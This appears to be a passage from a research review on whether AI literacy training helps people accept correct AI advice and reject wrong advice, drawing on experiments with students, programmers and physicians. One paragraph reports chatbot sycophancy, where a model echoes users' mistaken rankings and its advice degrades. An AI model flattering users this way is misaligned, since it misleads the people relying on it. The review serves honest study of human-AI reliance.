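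People with more AI literacy were more likely to end up on the assistant's side. Participants rated their own literacy by saying how familiar they were with seven AI-related items. In the model that Yazan and colleagues fitted, someone one standard deviation above average in literacy had roughly a 65% chance of switching from approval to rejection, compared with about 56% for someone of average literacy. Yet people with more literacy rated the assistant as less competent, and the conversation did not change their confidence in the experts detectably more than it changed other people's.

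Yazan and colleagues offer two explanations for why people with more AI literacy trusted the assistant less but followed it more, though they tested neither. These people may have overrated their ability to judge the assistant's arguments, or they may have used its advice strategically without thinking highly of it. A third possibility is that they found the arguments good. The assistant never told anyone what to decide, and a person can accept an argument on its merits while having a low opinion of whoever made it.

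The task had no right answer, and each person made only one decision, about one set of arguments that all favored the same side. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same people would have resisted bad advice.

### How students say they write with AI

Hossain tested his view that literacy changes how people rely on AI but not how much. He surveyed 382 undergraduates at a US university and sorted them into four types by the statements they agreed with most. Strategic students (34%) use AI for chosen purposes and check its output. Instrumental students (31%) give it limited jobs such as rephrasing a sentence, and Dialogic students (30%) develop text with it over several rounds. Dependent students (4.5%) hand over whole writing tasks and barely revise the result.

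Among students with similar experience of AI, each extra point on the seven-point AI literacy scale was associated with about 90% lower odds of being Dependent rather than Strategic. Only 17 students were Dependent, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 97%. Literacy did not predict how heavily students relied on AI overall once Hossain allowed for their experience and their beliefs about how useful AI is. He takes these results as confirming his view.

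The data support this less well than they seem to. One literacy item is "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content," and one Strategic item is about verifying facts in AI-generated text. A student who considers herself careful will tend to agree with both, whether or not she catches errors in practice.

Hossain's intensity score doesn't measure deference, because it averages answers to all 20 statements about reliance, and eight of those describe Strategic use. A student who checks everything the chatbot writes would therefore score as relying on it more.

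Strategic students also say they use AI much less. They averaged 2.3 on a seven-point scale for using it to plan their writing, compared with 4.6 for Instrumental students, and they also scored lowest for drafting, revising and editing. So AI-literate students more often belong to the type that uses AI least, which looks more like lower deference than unchanged deference. Part of the gap may come from students who refuse AI on principle, as about 13% of those who answered an open question did. Hossain notes that the survey scores class these students as low-intensity Strategic users.

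### The measure or the outcome?

Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy with a test and mostly asked people whether they wanted to use AI, while Yazan and colleagues had people rate their own literacy and recorded a decision they made. Either difference could explain the studies' opposite results.

| | Measure of AI literacy | Outcome | People with more literacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tully and colleagues | Mostly a knowledge test | Wanting or using AI | Lower, except for tasks not seen as distinctly human |
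| Yazan and colleagues | Self-rating | Trust in the AI's competence | Lower |
| Yazan and colleagues | Self-rating | Siding with the AI | Higher |
| Pitts and colleagues | Self-rating | Trust in the AI | Slightly higher |
| Pitts and colleagues | Self-rating | Appropriate reliance | No clear difference |
| Hossain | Self-rating | Belonging to the Dependent type | Lower |

Whether people with more AI literacy defer less depends on which outcome is measured. Yazan and colleagues used a single literacy scale, and people who scored high on it trusted the AI less but followed its advice more. The choice of literacy measure can't explain that difference, so a result about trust or willingness is a poor guide to what people do with advice.

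Deciding to ask an AI is different from deciding to accept its answer. Suppose one person asks a chatbot about 40 of the 100 questions that come up in her job and accepts 90% of the answers, while a colleague asks about 80 and accepts 60%. The colleague is more receptive to AI and uses more of its answers, 48 against 36, but the first person defers more often when she gets an answer. People with more AI literacy could want AI less, as Tully and colleagues found, and still follow it more readily when they use it. Pitts and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues gave everyone the advice, so their experiments don't measure the decision to ask.

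There is weaker evidence that the way literacy is measured affects the result. Tully and colleagues found that people who did better on a knowledge test reported using AI less. In Hossain's survey, students who rated their own literacy higher at first seemed to rely on AI more. Both studies used self-reported AI use, so the difference might come from how they measured literacy. But half of Hossain's literacy score comes from questions about experience, including whether students have used AI for writing in their subject. When he entered experience separately, the rest of the score no longer predicted how much students relied on AI. The results may therefore differ because Tully and colleagues measured knowledge while Hossain's result reflects experience, rather than because one study used a test and the other used self-ratings.

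Experience with chatbots could explain why self-rated literacy went with slightly more trust in the Florida experiment and slightly less in the flood budget experiment. Yazan and colleagues accounted for how often people used chatbots, and found that frequent users trusted the assistant more. The simple correlation in the Florida data is not adjusted for use. Students there who knew more about AI may have trusted it more because they also used it more.

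To find out how much the measure of AI literacy matters, researchers would have to give the same people a knowledge test and a self-rating, ask how often they use AI, and then give them a mix of correct and wrong advice. If test scores predicted how well people told correct advice from wrong and self-ratings didn't, the flat result in Florida would be weak evidence about people who really know more. If neither predicted it, the questionnaire alone wouldn't explain the flat result.

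### When the advice is bad

How much advice literate people accept may also depend on how good the advice is. In the earlier example, users A and B both accepted 70% of the answers, but only because half of the answers were correct. If nine in ten were correct, B, the better judge, would accept 86% of all answers and look more deferential than A, who would still accept 70%. If only two in ten were correct, B would accept 58% and look less deferential, although her judgement and threshold would be the same in both cases.

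Something like this may have happened in earlier research on AI literacy. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, by Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, is a registered report on how literacy affects people's handling of bad advice. Reviewers assess a registered report's question and method before anyone collects data, and the journal *Business & Information Systems Engineering* lists this one as accepted. Its protocol criticizes earlier experiments in which people who knew more about AI took more of its advice. There was little sign in those experiments that the AI ever gave bad advice, so taking more of it was usually a good idea.

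Leffrang and colleagues planned to have programmers attempt a task, see an AI's advice and then settle on an answer. The AI may give bad advice because it lacks information. For example, if it can't see the data file a programmer is working with, it has to guess the column names, and the code fails when the guess is wrong. A programmer who understands this can attribute the failure to the missing file, while one who doesn't may conclude that the AI is no good and ignore its advice on the next task, even if that advice is right. The researchers therefore predicted that AI-literate programmers would take less of the bad advice but relatively more of the good advice that comes after it.

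OwnYourAI's *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, an AI vendor's summary of the article, reports that the finished study involved 542 programmers in the US and that those with more AI literacy relied less on the AI's advice, especially when it was flawed. If the summary is accurate, these programmers both deferred less and judged the advice better, which counts against the hypothesis that competence leaves deference unchanged.

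But a vendor's summary is weak evidence for that, and programming skill may be a confounder. Programmers who know a lot about AI may also be better at programming, and people who can write the code themselves need advice less and are more likely to notice its mistakes. The Florida students who rated their programming knowledge highly used the chatbot's advice no better than others did, but those were self-ratings by undergraduates. To separate the two kinds of knowledge, researchers would have to compare equally skilled programmers who differ only in what they know about AI.

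### Digital literacy and AI literacy

People who are generally skilled with technology may trust AI more, even where people who know more about AI trust it less. Haritz and colleagues describe a study of medical AI in which digital literacy increased trust while AI literacy reduced it, because people with more AI literacy were more aware of the risks. For example, a patient who already books appointments and reads her test results online may see an AI diagnosis as one more convenience, while a patient who knows how these systems learn may want to know whether the training data included people like her.

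Tully and colleagues found a similar split outside medicine. People with higher AI literacy scores were generally more willing to adopt new technology but less receptive to AI. An employer who chooses staff to check an AI's work because they are good with computers could therefore end up with people who trust the AI more than average.

These results are about trust and willingness, not deference, so we can't tell from them whether a patient with high digital literacy would accept more wrong diagnoses, or whether one with high AI literacy would reject correct ones. But they suggest that the two kinds of literacy should be measured separately, because their opposite links with trust could cancel out in a combined score.

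## What teaching changes

Researchers can separate the effect of AI literacy from that of education or experience by teaching only some people, preferably chosen at random, and then giving everyone the same mix of correct and wrong advice. Few have done this, and most of the lessons were short.

### Four minutes of reading about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short AI literacy text on final-year students at Estonian secondary schools. They randomly gave each student either the full text or a control text containing only its introduction, which described what ChatGPT is good for. The full text also explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next piece of text, described its main limitations with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave tips for using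 it. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the control. The analysis covered 19 students who read the full text and 17 who read the control.

The students then attempted eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer and reasoning, and four of the eight answers were wrong. One of the wrong answers concerned a man who believes his clock is five minutes fast and the time is noon. His clock must show 12:05, but GPT-4o said it showed 11:55 and based the rest of its answer on that time. A student could catch this mistake by reading carefully, without knowing anything about language models.

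Across both groups, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers, and 34 of the 36 students accepted at least one. Those who read the full text accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers than the control group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. The table gives the rates for both groups, with d′ and c calculated from the group averages.

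| | Control text | Full text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| All answers accepted | 68.4% | 55.9% |
| Good choices | 62.5% | 57.2% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | −0.51 | −0.15 |

Of the four possible results, this is closest to less deference with the same discrimination. Students who read the full text accepted less advice, both correct and incorrect. The reduction was larger for correct advice, so they made slightly fewer good choices. Their judgement may even have got worse, but with so few students the difference in d′ could well be due to chance.

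The text may have just made students warier in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because general wariness should have reduced acceptance of wrong answers too. But with 36 students, the true change in overreliance could plausibly be anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. A fall of 12 points in the acceptance of both correct and wrong answers would fit the results. The range for overreliance is also too wide to support Puppart and Aru's suggestion that a larger study would probably find only a small effect. Showing that deference stayed the same to within ten points would take a little over 100 students in each group, if acceptance rates vary between students about as much as they did here.

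The text also couldn't teach students to solve the puzzles. Students who rejected ChatGPT's answer chose from four other options. After rejecting a wrong answer, they picked the right one in 22 of 69 cases, not much better than the 17 or so expected from guessing. Many apparently rejected the answer without being able to work out the right one.

The experiment's layout may have exaggerated underreliance because the four options never included ChatGPT's own answer. A student who turned down a correct answer to work through the puzzle herself therefore counted as rejecting good advice, even if she then reached the same result. Students who had just read tips on using ChatGPT wisely might have been more inclined to work through the puzzle themselves.

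Puppart and Aru also left out five students who read the full text in under 30 seconds. This removed hasty readers from the taught group only, so the assignment to groups was no longer fully random.

Students in the taught group reported learning more than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not clearly more about its limitations, although much of the text was about them. Perhaps the students already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes. If so, the text was mostly a general warning, which could well lower deference without improving judgement.

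### Telling people to be sceptical

A lesson can also be as short as a few sentences. In the Paderborn experiment, Peters and Scharlau told all participants that the AI was very good at sorting images but might still make some errors, and that they should use it. They also told a randomly chosen half that people can easily see some of these errors, that human intuition is a useful guide to the others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

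Some participants judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated, and others sorted abstract shapes into two types. The advice was about 90% accurate at first, then dropped in steps to 45% before returning to 90%.

The sceptical instruction didn't help. AI advice raised participants' d′ for sorting the images by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the neutral group. The difference is small and the plausible ranges overlap, so the instruction may have had no overall effect. The clearest difference was that the sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice. They may also have lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

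Deference hardly changed. Final answers matched the advice 76.8% of the time in the sceptical group and 77.8% in the neutral group. When their first answers differed from the advice, the two groups switched to it at rates within half a percentage point of each other. Peters and Scharlau calculated that the match rates were about 14 times as likely if the instruction made no difference as under the alternative they tested. This is better evidence for unchanged deference than a failure to find an effect. It is probably weaker than it looks, though, because the calculation covers some 28,000 decisions by only 131 people, and decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

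On these figures, the instruction barely changed deference or judgement, and the small change in judgement was for the worse. One reason may be that the instruction recommended intuition. Without advice, participants had an average d′ of 0.95, which corresponds to sorting about 68% of images correctly. The AI was right more often than that for most of the experiment, so people who overruled it on a hunch would often have been wrong.

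Peters and Scharlau had predicted that the sceptical group would do better, but it did so only when people sorted shapes in the laboratory. When people did the same task online, the sceptical group did worse.

Chatbots usually display an even shorter warning than this. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested such a warning in a randomized trial in medical education and concluded that it fails.

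More specific texts seem to have done better. Puppart and Aru describe an experiment in which Chiang and Yin (2021) warned people that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data. The warning significantly reduced overreliance. In principle, such a warning can improve judgement as well as lower deference, because it gives people a reason to doubt some answers more than others. A loan officer who knows that a system was trained only on salaried applicants has reason to check its recommendation for a freelancer. To know whether the warning improved judgement, we would also need to know whether people kept accepting the AI's advice on familiar cases.

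Only one intervention is reported to have reduced both overreliance and underreliance. According to Puppart and Aru, it was a five-minute text on AI literacy tested by Morrill and Noetel (2023). Wariness alone wouldn't reduce underreliance, so people must have judged the advice better. The text took about as long to read as the Estonian one, so length doesn't explain the different results. The participants might, since Morrill and Noetel tested university students. The type of AI might also matter, since the earlier experiments used simulated systems and Puppart and Aru used ChatGPT's real answers. The Estonian study was also small enough that the difference might be due to chance.

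### Practising with a chatbot

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tried a longer lesson, a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can still be wrong. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt if needed. Two days later, 116 pupils worked through six science problems with a chatbot. Of these, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not.

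Each of the six problems came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts contained everything the chatbot needed. The other three left out something important, which usually led to a vague or incomplete answer. Pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own, but they didn't know that some of the suggested prompts were incomplete.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
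| Incomplete prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Average d′ | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Pupils who attended the workshop accepted fewer suggestions, about 63% compared with 73%. Most of the drop was in the incomplete prompts, which suggests that the pupils also judged the prompts better. But the difference in d′, a measure of discrimination, was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so the evidence is stronger for lower deference than for better discrimination.

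Clerc and colleagues report that the workshop didn't change "response bias", which sounds like unchanged deference. However, they measured it with a number called β, which doesn't behave like c. The two are related by this formula:

ln β = c × d′

When d′ is close to zero, β stays close to 1 however readily people accept suggestions. Based on the acceptance rates in the table, β is almost the same without the workshop (about 0.79) as with it (0.81). But c is −0.62 without the workshop and −0.35 with it, a clear move towards rejecting suggestions. Researchers who want to know whether teaching changes deference should report c or the plain acceptance rate, especially when people are poor at telling good advice from bad.

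The suggestions were also prompts on an exercise sheet, not answers from an AI. Rejecting a poorly worded prompt is closer to AI fluency than to doubting what a chatbot claims. But the workshop pupils also treated the chatbot's answers differently. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct depended more on whether the prompt had been complete than the other pupils' judgements did. After using an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. Their final answers were slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

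These results are encouraging, but the groups may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the school timetable and had no measure of the pupils' ability in science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

Rewriting a prompt can change the advice a chatbot gives. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examines this in longer conversations. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. When participants put their own mistakes into the conversation, the chatbot's advice got worse, and so did their final work. Lessons in AI literacy and prompting improved the advice by making the chatbot less likely to repeat a user's wrong ranking, but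 they didn't completely stop users' errors from carrying over into the advice.

Teaching can therefore help people even if it changes neither their judgement nor their deference. User A in the earlier example couldn't tell correct advice from wrong, but still got more final answers right when the AI was more accurate. If A learned to write prompts that made the AI more accurate, A would benefit without getting better at spotting errors. Puppart and Aru couldn't have detected such a benefit, because their students saw fixed screenshots and couldn't prompt ChatGPT themselves.

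### Why the lessons had different effects

The three experiments with both taught and untaught groups, and with rates of acceptance for both, compare as follows.

| | Lesson | Bad advice | Judgement | Deference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puppart and Aru | 4-minute text on how ChatGPT works and fails | 4 of 8 answers | No improvement, perhaps worse | Lower |
| Peters and Scharlau | Brief instruction to stay sceptical | About 20% of answers | Little change, perhaps slightly worse | Unchanged |
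| Clerc and colleagues | 2-hour workshop with practice | 3 of 6 prompts | Perhaps better | Lower |

None of these interventions clearly fits the hypothesis that competence improves judgement without changing deference. The instruction in Paderborn left deference unchanged but didn't improve judgement. The French workshop may have improved judgement, but it also made pupils less willing to accept suggestions. Morrill and Noetel's text could fit the hypothesis if the extra correct advice people accepted roughly balanced the wrong advice they stopped accepting.

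These three lessons don't show whether longer lessons work better, because the workshop, which was the longest and had the most promising result, also differed from the Estonian text in nearly every other way. Workshop pupils practised and worked with others, and their task two days later closely resembled what they had practised, although the subject was different. A pupil who has spent an hour asking whether a prompt leaves anything out will probably ask the same question about the next prompt. The Estonian students read about hallucinations and then had to find errors in arithmetic and logic, which their text hadn't shown them how to do.

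Higher literacy scores after a lesson don't by themselves show that people will handle advice better. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about AI by role-playing the training of a language model. They then scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale (55.2 against 51.4), with clear gains on data and on understanding and programming AI, but the groups didn't clearly differ on the scale's two items about AI persuasion. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' views of AI, including how well they thought they knew ChatGPT's limits, barely correlated (0.01) with their final scores on the science problems. A school that judges a course by how much pupils say they learned could easily keep one that doesn't help them find errors.

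### Trained physicians in Lahore

In two trials from Lahore, Pakistan, every physician had trained in using AI. The researchers randomized something else, so neither trial can show what the training changed.

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers trained 60 physicians, then gave a randomly chosen half a language model along with the usual reference sources, and the other half only the usual sources. The physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Graders scored the diagnoses they considered, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed.

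Among trained physicians, those with access to a language model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without. The adjusted difference was an estimated 27.5 percentage points, with a plausible range of 22.8 to 32.2. Both groups took about ten minutes per case. Untrained physicians might have gained just as much from access to the model.

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), also randomized physicians' access to a language model but found no significant gain. Comparing the two trials can't show that the Lahore training made the difference, because physicians weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other. They worked in different health systems, and the Lahore physicians without the model scored only 42.6%, which left a lot of room for improvement.

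The language model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians may have rejected correct suggestions, or asked the model poorer questions than the researchers did. If the gap came mainly from rejecting correct suggestions, these physicians would have done better by deferring more.

The other trial tested what happened when the model was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly selected 22 of the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for that group. The other 22 received the recommendations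 without these errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. The raw difference is 11.6 points, but the researchers report an adjusted loss of 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. An adjusted figure comes from a statistical model that tries to account for other differences, such as those between physicians or between cases. If the group with flawed advice happened to include more experienced physicians, the raw difference would understate the harm, and adjustment would make the loss larger. The raw difference is well within the adjusted range, so both figures support the same conclusion.

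The researchers also scored each physician's first-choice diagnosis. According to a copy of the trial's registration on MedPath, the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and an incorrect one none. Physicians given flawed advice earned 76.1% of the possible points, and the others earned 90.5%. After adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points.

These losses are averages over all six cases, although only three had errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the loss in the affected cases would be about twice as large, or 28 points on the main score. It would be smaller than that if physicians who noticed an error also became suspicious of the sound recommendations and lost points on those cases.

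The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information alone may explain it. A physician who reads a mistaken passage in a textbook may also make a worse diagnosis, without any bias in favour of machines. To show automation bias, researchers would have to tell some physicians that the errors came from an AI and others that the same errors came from a human colleague, and find that the errors did more harm when attributed to the AI.

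The trial also had no group without advice, so the loss is hard to interpret even as a measure of overreliance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a physician would score 60% alone and 85% with correct advice. If she spotted and ignored all three wrong recommendations, she would score about 60% on those cases and 85% on the others, for an average of 72.5%. That is close to the 73.3% that physicians with flawed advice scored, but her loss would come only from lacking the correct advice that the other group received on those three cases. Some physicians in the trial probably did follow wrong advice, but we can't work out how many from the size of the loss.

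For the same reason, the trial doesn't show that the training failed. Physicians were evidently still vulnerable to bad advice after twenty hours of training, but they might have done even worse without it. A later trial in Lahore, which tested prompts to check the AI's advice, also included only trained physicians.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) studied medical students with much less preparation. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, 185 second-year students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who had done worst before using the AI improved most.

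Hayden and colleagues conclude that students didn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence, because both those who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. But students were rating how much the AI influenced them, not whether the influence was good. A student who dropped a correct diagnosis because of the AI and one who adopted a correct diagnosis because of it should both have given it a high rating. The 26 students who got worse are better evidence that some accepted bad advice after the lecture. The study had no group without the lecture, so we can't tell whether the lecture reduced that number.

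To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to randomize both the training and the errors, so that some physicians in each group receive correct advice and others receive flawed advice. Suppose the errors lowered untrained physicians' scores by 20 points and trained physicians' scores by 10. Training would then have reduced the harm, perhaps by helping physicians notice errors or perhaps by making them use the model less. The researchers would also need trained and untrained physicians who work without advice, to measure how much each group gains from correct advice. If trained physicians lost less to errors but gained as much from correct advice as untrained ones, they would have learned to judge the advice better. If they also gained less from correct advice, the training might only have made them warier.

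## Why knowing about errors may not lead to checking

The travel agent who passed on the chatbot's wrong answer about passports knew that chatbots make mistakes. To catch this one, he would have had to suspect the answer, decide it was worth checking, know enough to check it, and overrule the chatbot. A general lesson on AI errors probably helps most with the first of these steps, and he could still fail at any later one.

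Suppose a chatbot user suspects half of the wrong answers he gets, checks 60% of those, recognises the error in 80% of his checks, and then overrules the chatbot 90% of the time. With these invented numbers, he would overrule only about 22% of the wrong answers. If a course taught him to suspect 70% of them and changed nothing else, he would overrule about 30%.

### Suspecting an error

Nothing about the passport answer looked wrong. When people struggle with a question themselves, the difficulty often prompts them to check their work. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant, fluent AI answers weaken that signal, especially for novices. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations made people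 more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge work they have done with AI. In the study, 246 people in the US solved 20 logic problems from the law school admission test. They had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) open beside the questions and had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence after each answer, and at the end they estimated how many problems they got right.

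Participants using ChatGPT got 13.0 problems right on average. An earlier sample of 3,543 people, who worked on the same problems without AI, averaged 9.5, so ChatGPT seems to have added about three and a half points. But participants thought they had got 16.5 right, more than anyone's actual score.

They overrated ChatGPT even more than they overrated themselves. They thought it would get nearly 18 out of 20 right on its own, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 runs. (Some of their estimates were above 20, which is impossible, but the best scorers, whose estimates varied much less, also put it at 18.) Someone who thinks ChatGPT gets 18 out of 20 right has little reason to suspect any particular answer.

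Participants also had little sense of which answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. For a randomly chosen pair of answers by the same person, one right and one wrong, confidence was higher in the right one about 62% of the time (a d′ of roughly 0.4). If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, this would be 50%.

Many participants hardly engaged with the problems. According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Aalto University's news release on the research, most people rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. The chat logs contain an average of 2.4 prompts per problem, but participants copied about three quarters of these largely from the problem itself. When asked how they had used the chatbot, 59% described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in the question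 and taking the answer.

Fernandes and colleagues ran a second study to test whether people overestimated their scores because they had no reason to be accurate. They promised a bonus for accurate estimates, but the 245 people who used ChatGPT still overestimated by 3.8 points. Another 207 people, who did the problems without AI, overestimated by 3.9. ChatGPT had raised both scores and estimates by about 3.5 points.

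This second comparison makes it doubtful that ChatGPT caused the overconfidence. People without it misjudged their performance just as much, and their confidence was about as good a guide to which answers were right. Koch concludes from the research as a whole that AI use can make people's self-assessment less accurate. In the first study, people with ChatGPT overestimated themselves more than the earlier sample without it, but the two samples were collected years apart. The second study suggests that people were already poor at noticing their errors and that ChatGPT didn't help.

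AI literacy didn't help either. Participants rated their own literacy on a 31-item questionnaire, and those who gave themselves higher ratings for technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlation was 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. In the first study, someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated understanding overestimated by about 0.8 points more than the average person, but scored no higher. Self-ratings for critically appraising AI and for using it in practice correlated more weakly with overestimation, mostly too weakly to distinguish from zero.

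Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the Aalto University release that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence". A correlation between two self-ratings can't show that one causes the other. People who generally think well of themselves will tend to overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test scores, even if neither affects the other. Fernandes and colleagues didn't give the questionnaire to the people who worked without AI. If people in that group who claimed to understand AI had also overestimated their scores, their use of ChatGPT couldn't have been the cause. Still, the results count against the idea that people who feel knowledgeable about AI are better at noticing when it has misled them.

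People can also trust an AI too little. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logical reasoning questions with AI advice. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less and rejected advice they should have accepted. Overconfident people in the ChatGPT experiments accepted too much instead, but they had overestimated what they achieved with an AI they thought was excellent. People will tend to defer too much if they overrate the AI, and too little if they overrate their own reasoning, as some of He and colleagues' participants did.

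He and colleagues tried to correct people's self-assessments with a tutorial. After people had answered some questions, it showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Their self-assessments became much more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately and performed worse. Across all participants, the improvement in appropriate reliance was not statistically significant.

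He and colleagues suggest that people who learned they were better than they had thought may have started to feel superior to the AI. If so, the tutorial could have changed only how much people deferred, without helping them tell correct advice from wrong. People who had overrated themselves would have deferred more, and those who had underrated themselves less. Learning about one's own ability therefore mainly helps people who defer too little because they overrate themselves.

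### Deciding whether to check

Suppose the travel agent does have a slight doubt about the passport answer, but six clients are waiting. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) uses an idea from behavioural economics to explain what he might do next. People weigh the benefits of engaging with a task against the effort it takes. If engaging seems worthwhile, they do the task themselves or check the AI's answer. Otherwise they accept the answer.

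In its simplest form, a check is worth making if:

chance that the answer is wrong × loss avoided > cost of the check

If a wrong passport answer would cost the agency €500 and looking up the rule takes €4 of the agent's time, the agent should check whenever he thinks the chance of an error is above 0.8%. If the chatbot recommends a restaurant and a bad meal would cost only €20 in goodwill, a €4 check is worthwhile only if he thinks that chance is above 20%.

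Knowing that AI makes mistakes affects only an agent's estimate of how likely an error is, and perhaps not by much. An agent who overrates the chatbot will underestimate that chance and skip checks he should make. But one who knows exactly how often it is wrong may still skip a check, and he may be right to. He may also skip a check that would be worthwhile for his employer, because it would take up his own lunch break, while the agency would pay for the mistake.

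A survey described by Koch fits this account. Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. Those who trusted the AI more put less effort into critical thinking, as we would expect if they saw less to gain from it. Those with more confidence in their own abilities did more to evaluate and steer the AI's output, perhaps because they found checking easier. But the workers were describing their own behavior, and confident people may just describe themselves as more critical.

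The account also explains why showing people the AI's reasoning has often failed to reduce overreliance. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as working out the answer, it doesn't make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance should fall when an explanation does reduce the effort. For example, a chatbot could link its passport answer to the right paragraph on a government website. Such an easy check should improve discrimination rather than just make people warier, because it gives different results for correct and wrong answers.

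An older approach makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), published before ChatGPT existed, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions". According to He and colleagues, the three versions required people to ask for the AI's advice before seeing it, give their own answer first, or wait for the advice to appear.

These forcing functions reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. The forcing functions also mostly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. A delay doesn't ensure that people use the time to think, and a fall in overreliance doesn't by itself show better judgement.

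Bo and colleagues measured how people responded to correct advice too. They randomly assigned each of the 400 people in their experiment with logic questions and jars of beans to see GPT-4o's advice in one of four forms:

- Plain advice, with a recommended answer and an explanation.
- The same advice with a disclaimer reminding people to verify it, because the model might not have complete information about their situation.
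- The same advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. These were words to which the model had assigned a low probability as it wrote them.
- An implicit answer, which argued for an option without naming it, or gave every step of an estimate except the final calculation.

The table shows the acceptance rates on the logic questions when people's first answers differed from the advice, with d′ and c calculated from those rates.

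| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

With the one-sentence disclaimer on the screen, people accepted less wrong advice and slightly more correct advice. Their discrimination seems to have improved while their deference hardly changed. The hypothesis predicts this pattern for competence, but here it came from the disclaimer. The highlighting mostly reduced deference, as people accepted less of both kinds of advice. The implicit answers also reduced deference and may have improved discrimination, though not clearly.

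The evidence for the disclaimer is weak. Bo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for its effect on their appropriate reliance ratio, but they seem to have used one-sided tests, since none of their p-values is above 0.5. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.08. They also tested three interventions on two tasks, so one promising result could easily be luck. Kıyak and colleagues found that a similar warning failed in medical education.

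In the bean task, no intervention improved appropriate reliance. If we count people as accepting advice when they moved more than halfway towards it, those who saw plain advice accepted 80% of the good advice and 61% of the bad. Those who saw implicit answers accepted 45% of each, so they did not distinguish good advice from bad. Bo and colleagues think that some people didn't consider the final calculation worth the effort. If so, the intervention had the problem Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, because it made the advice take more effort to use without making it easier to check.

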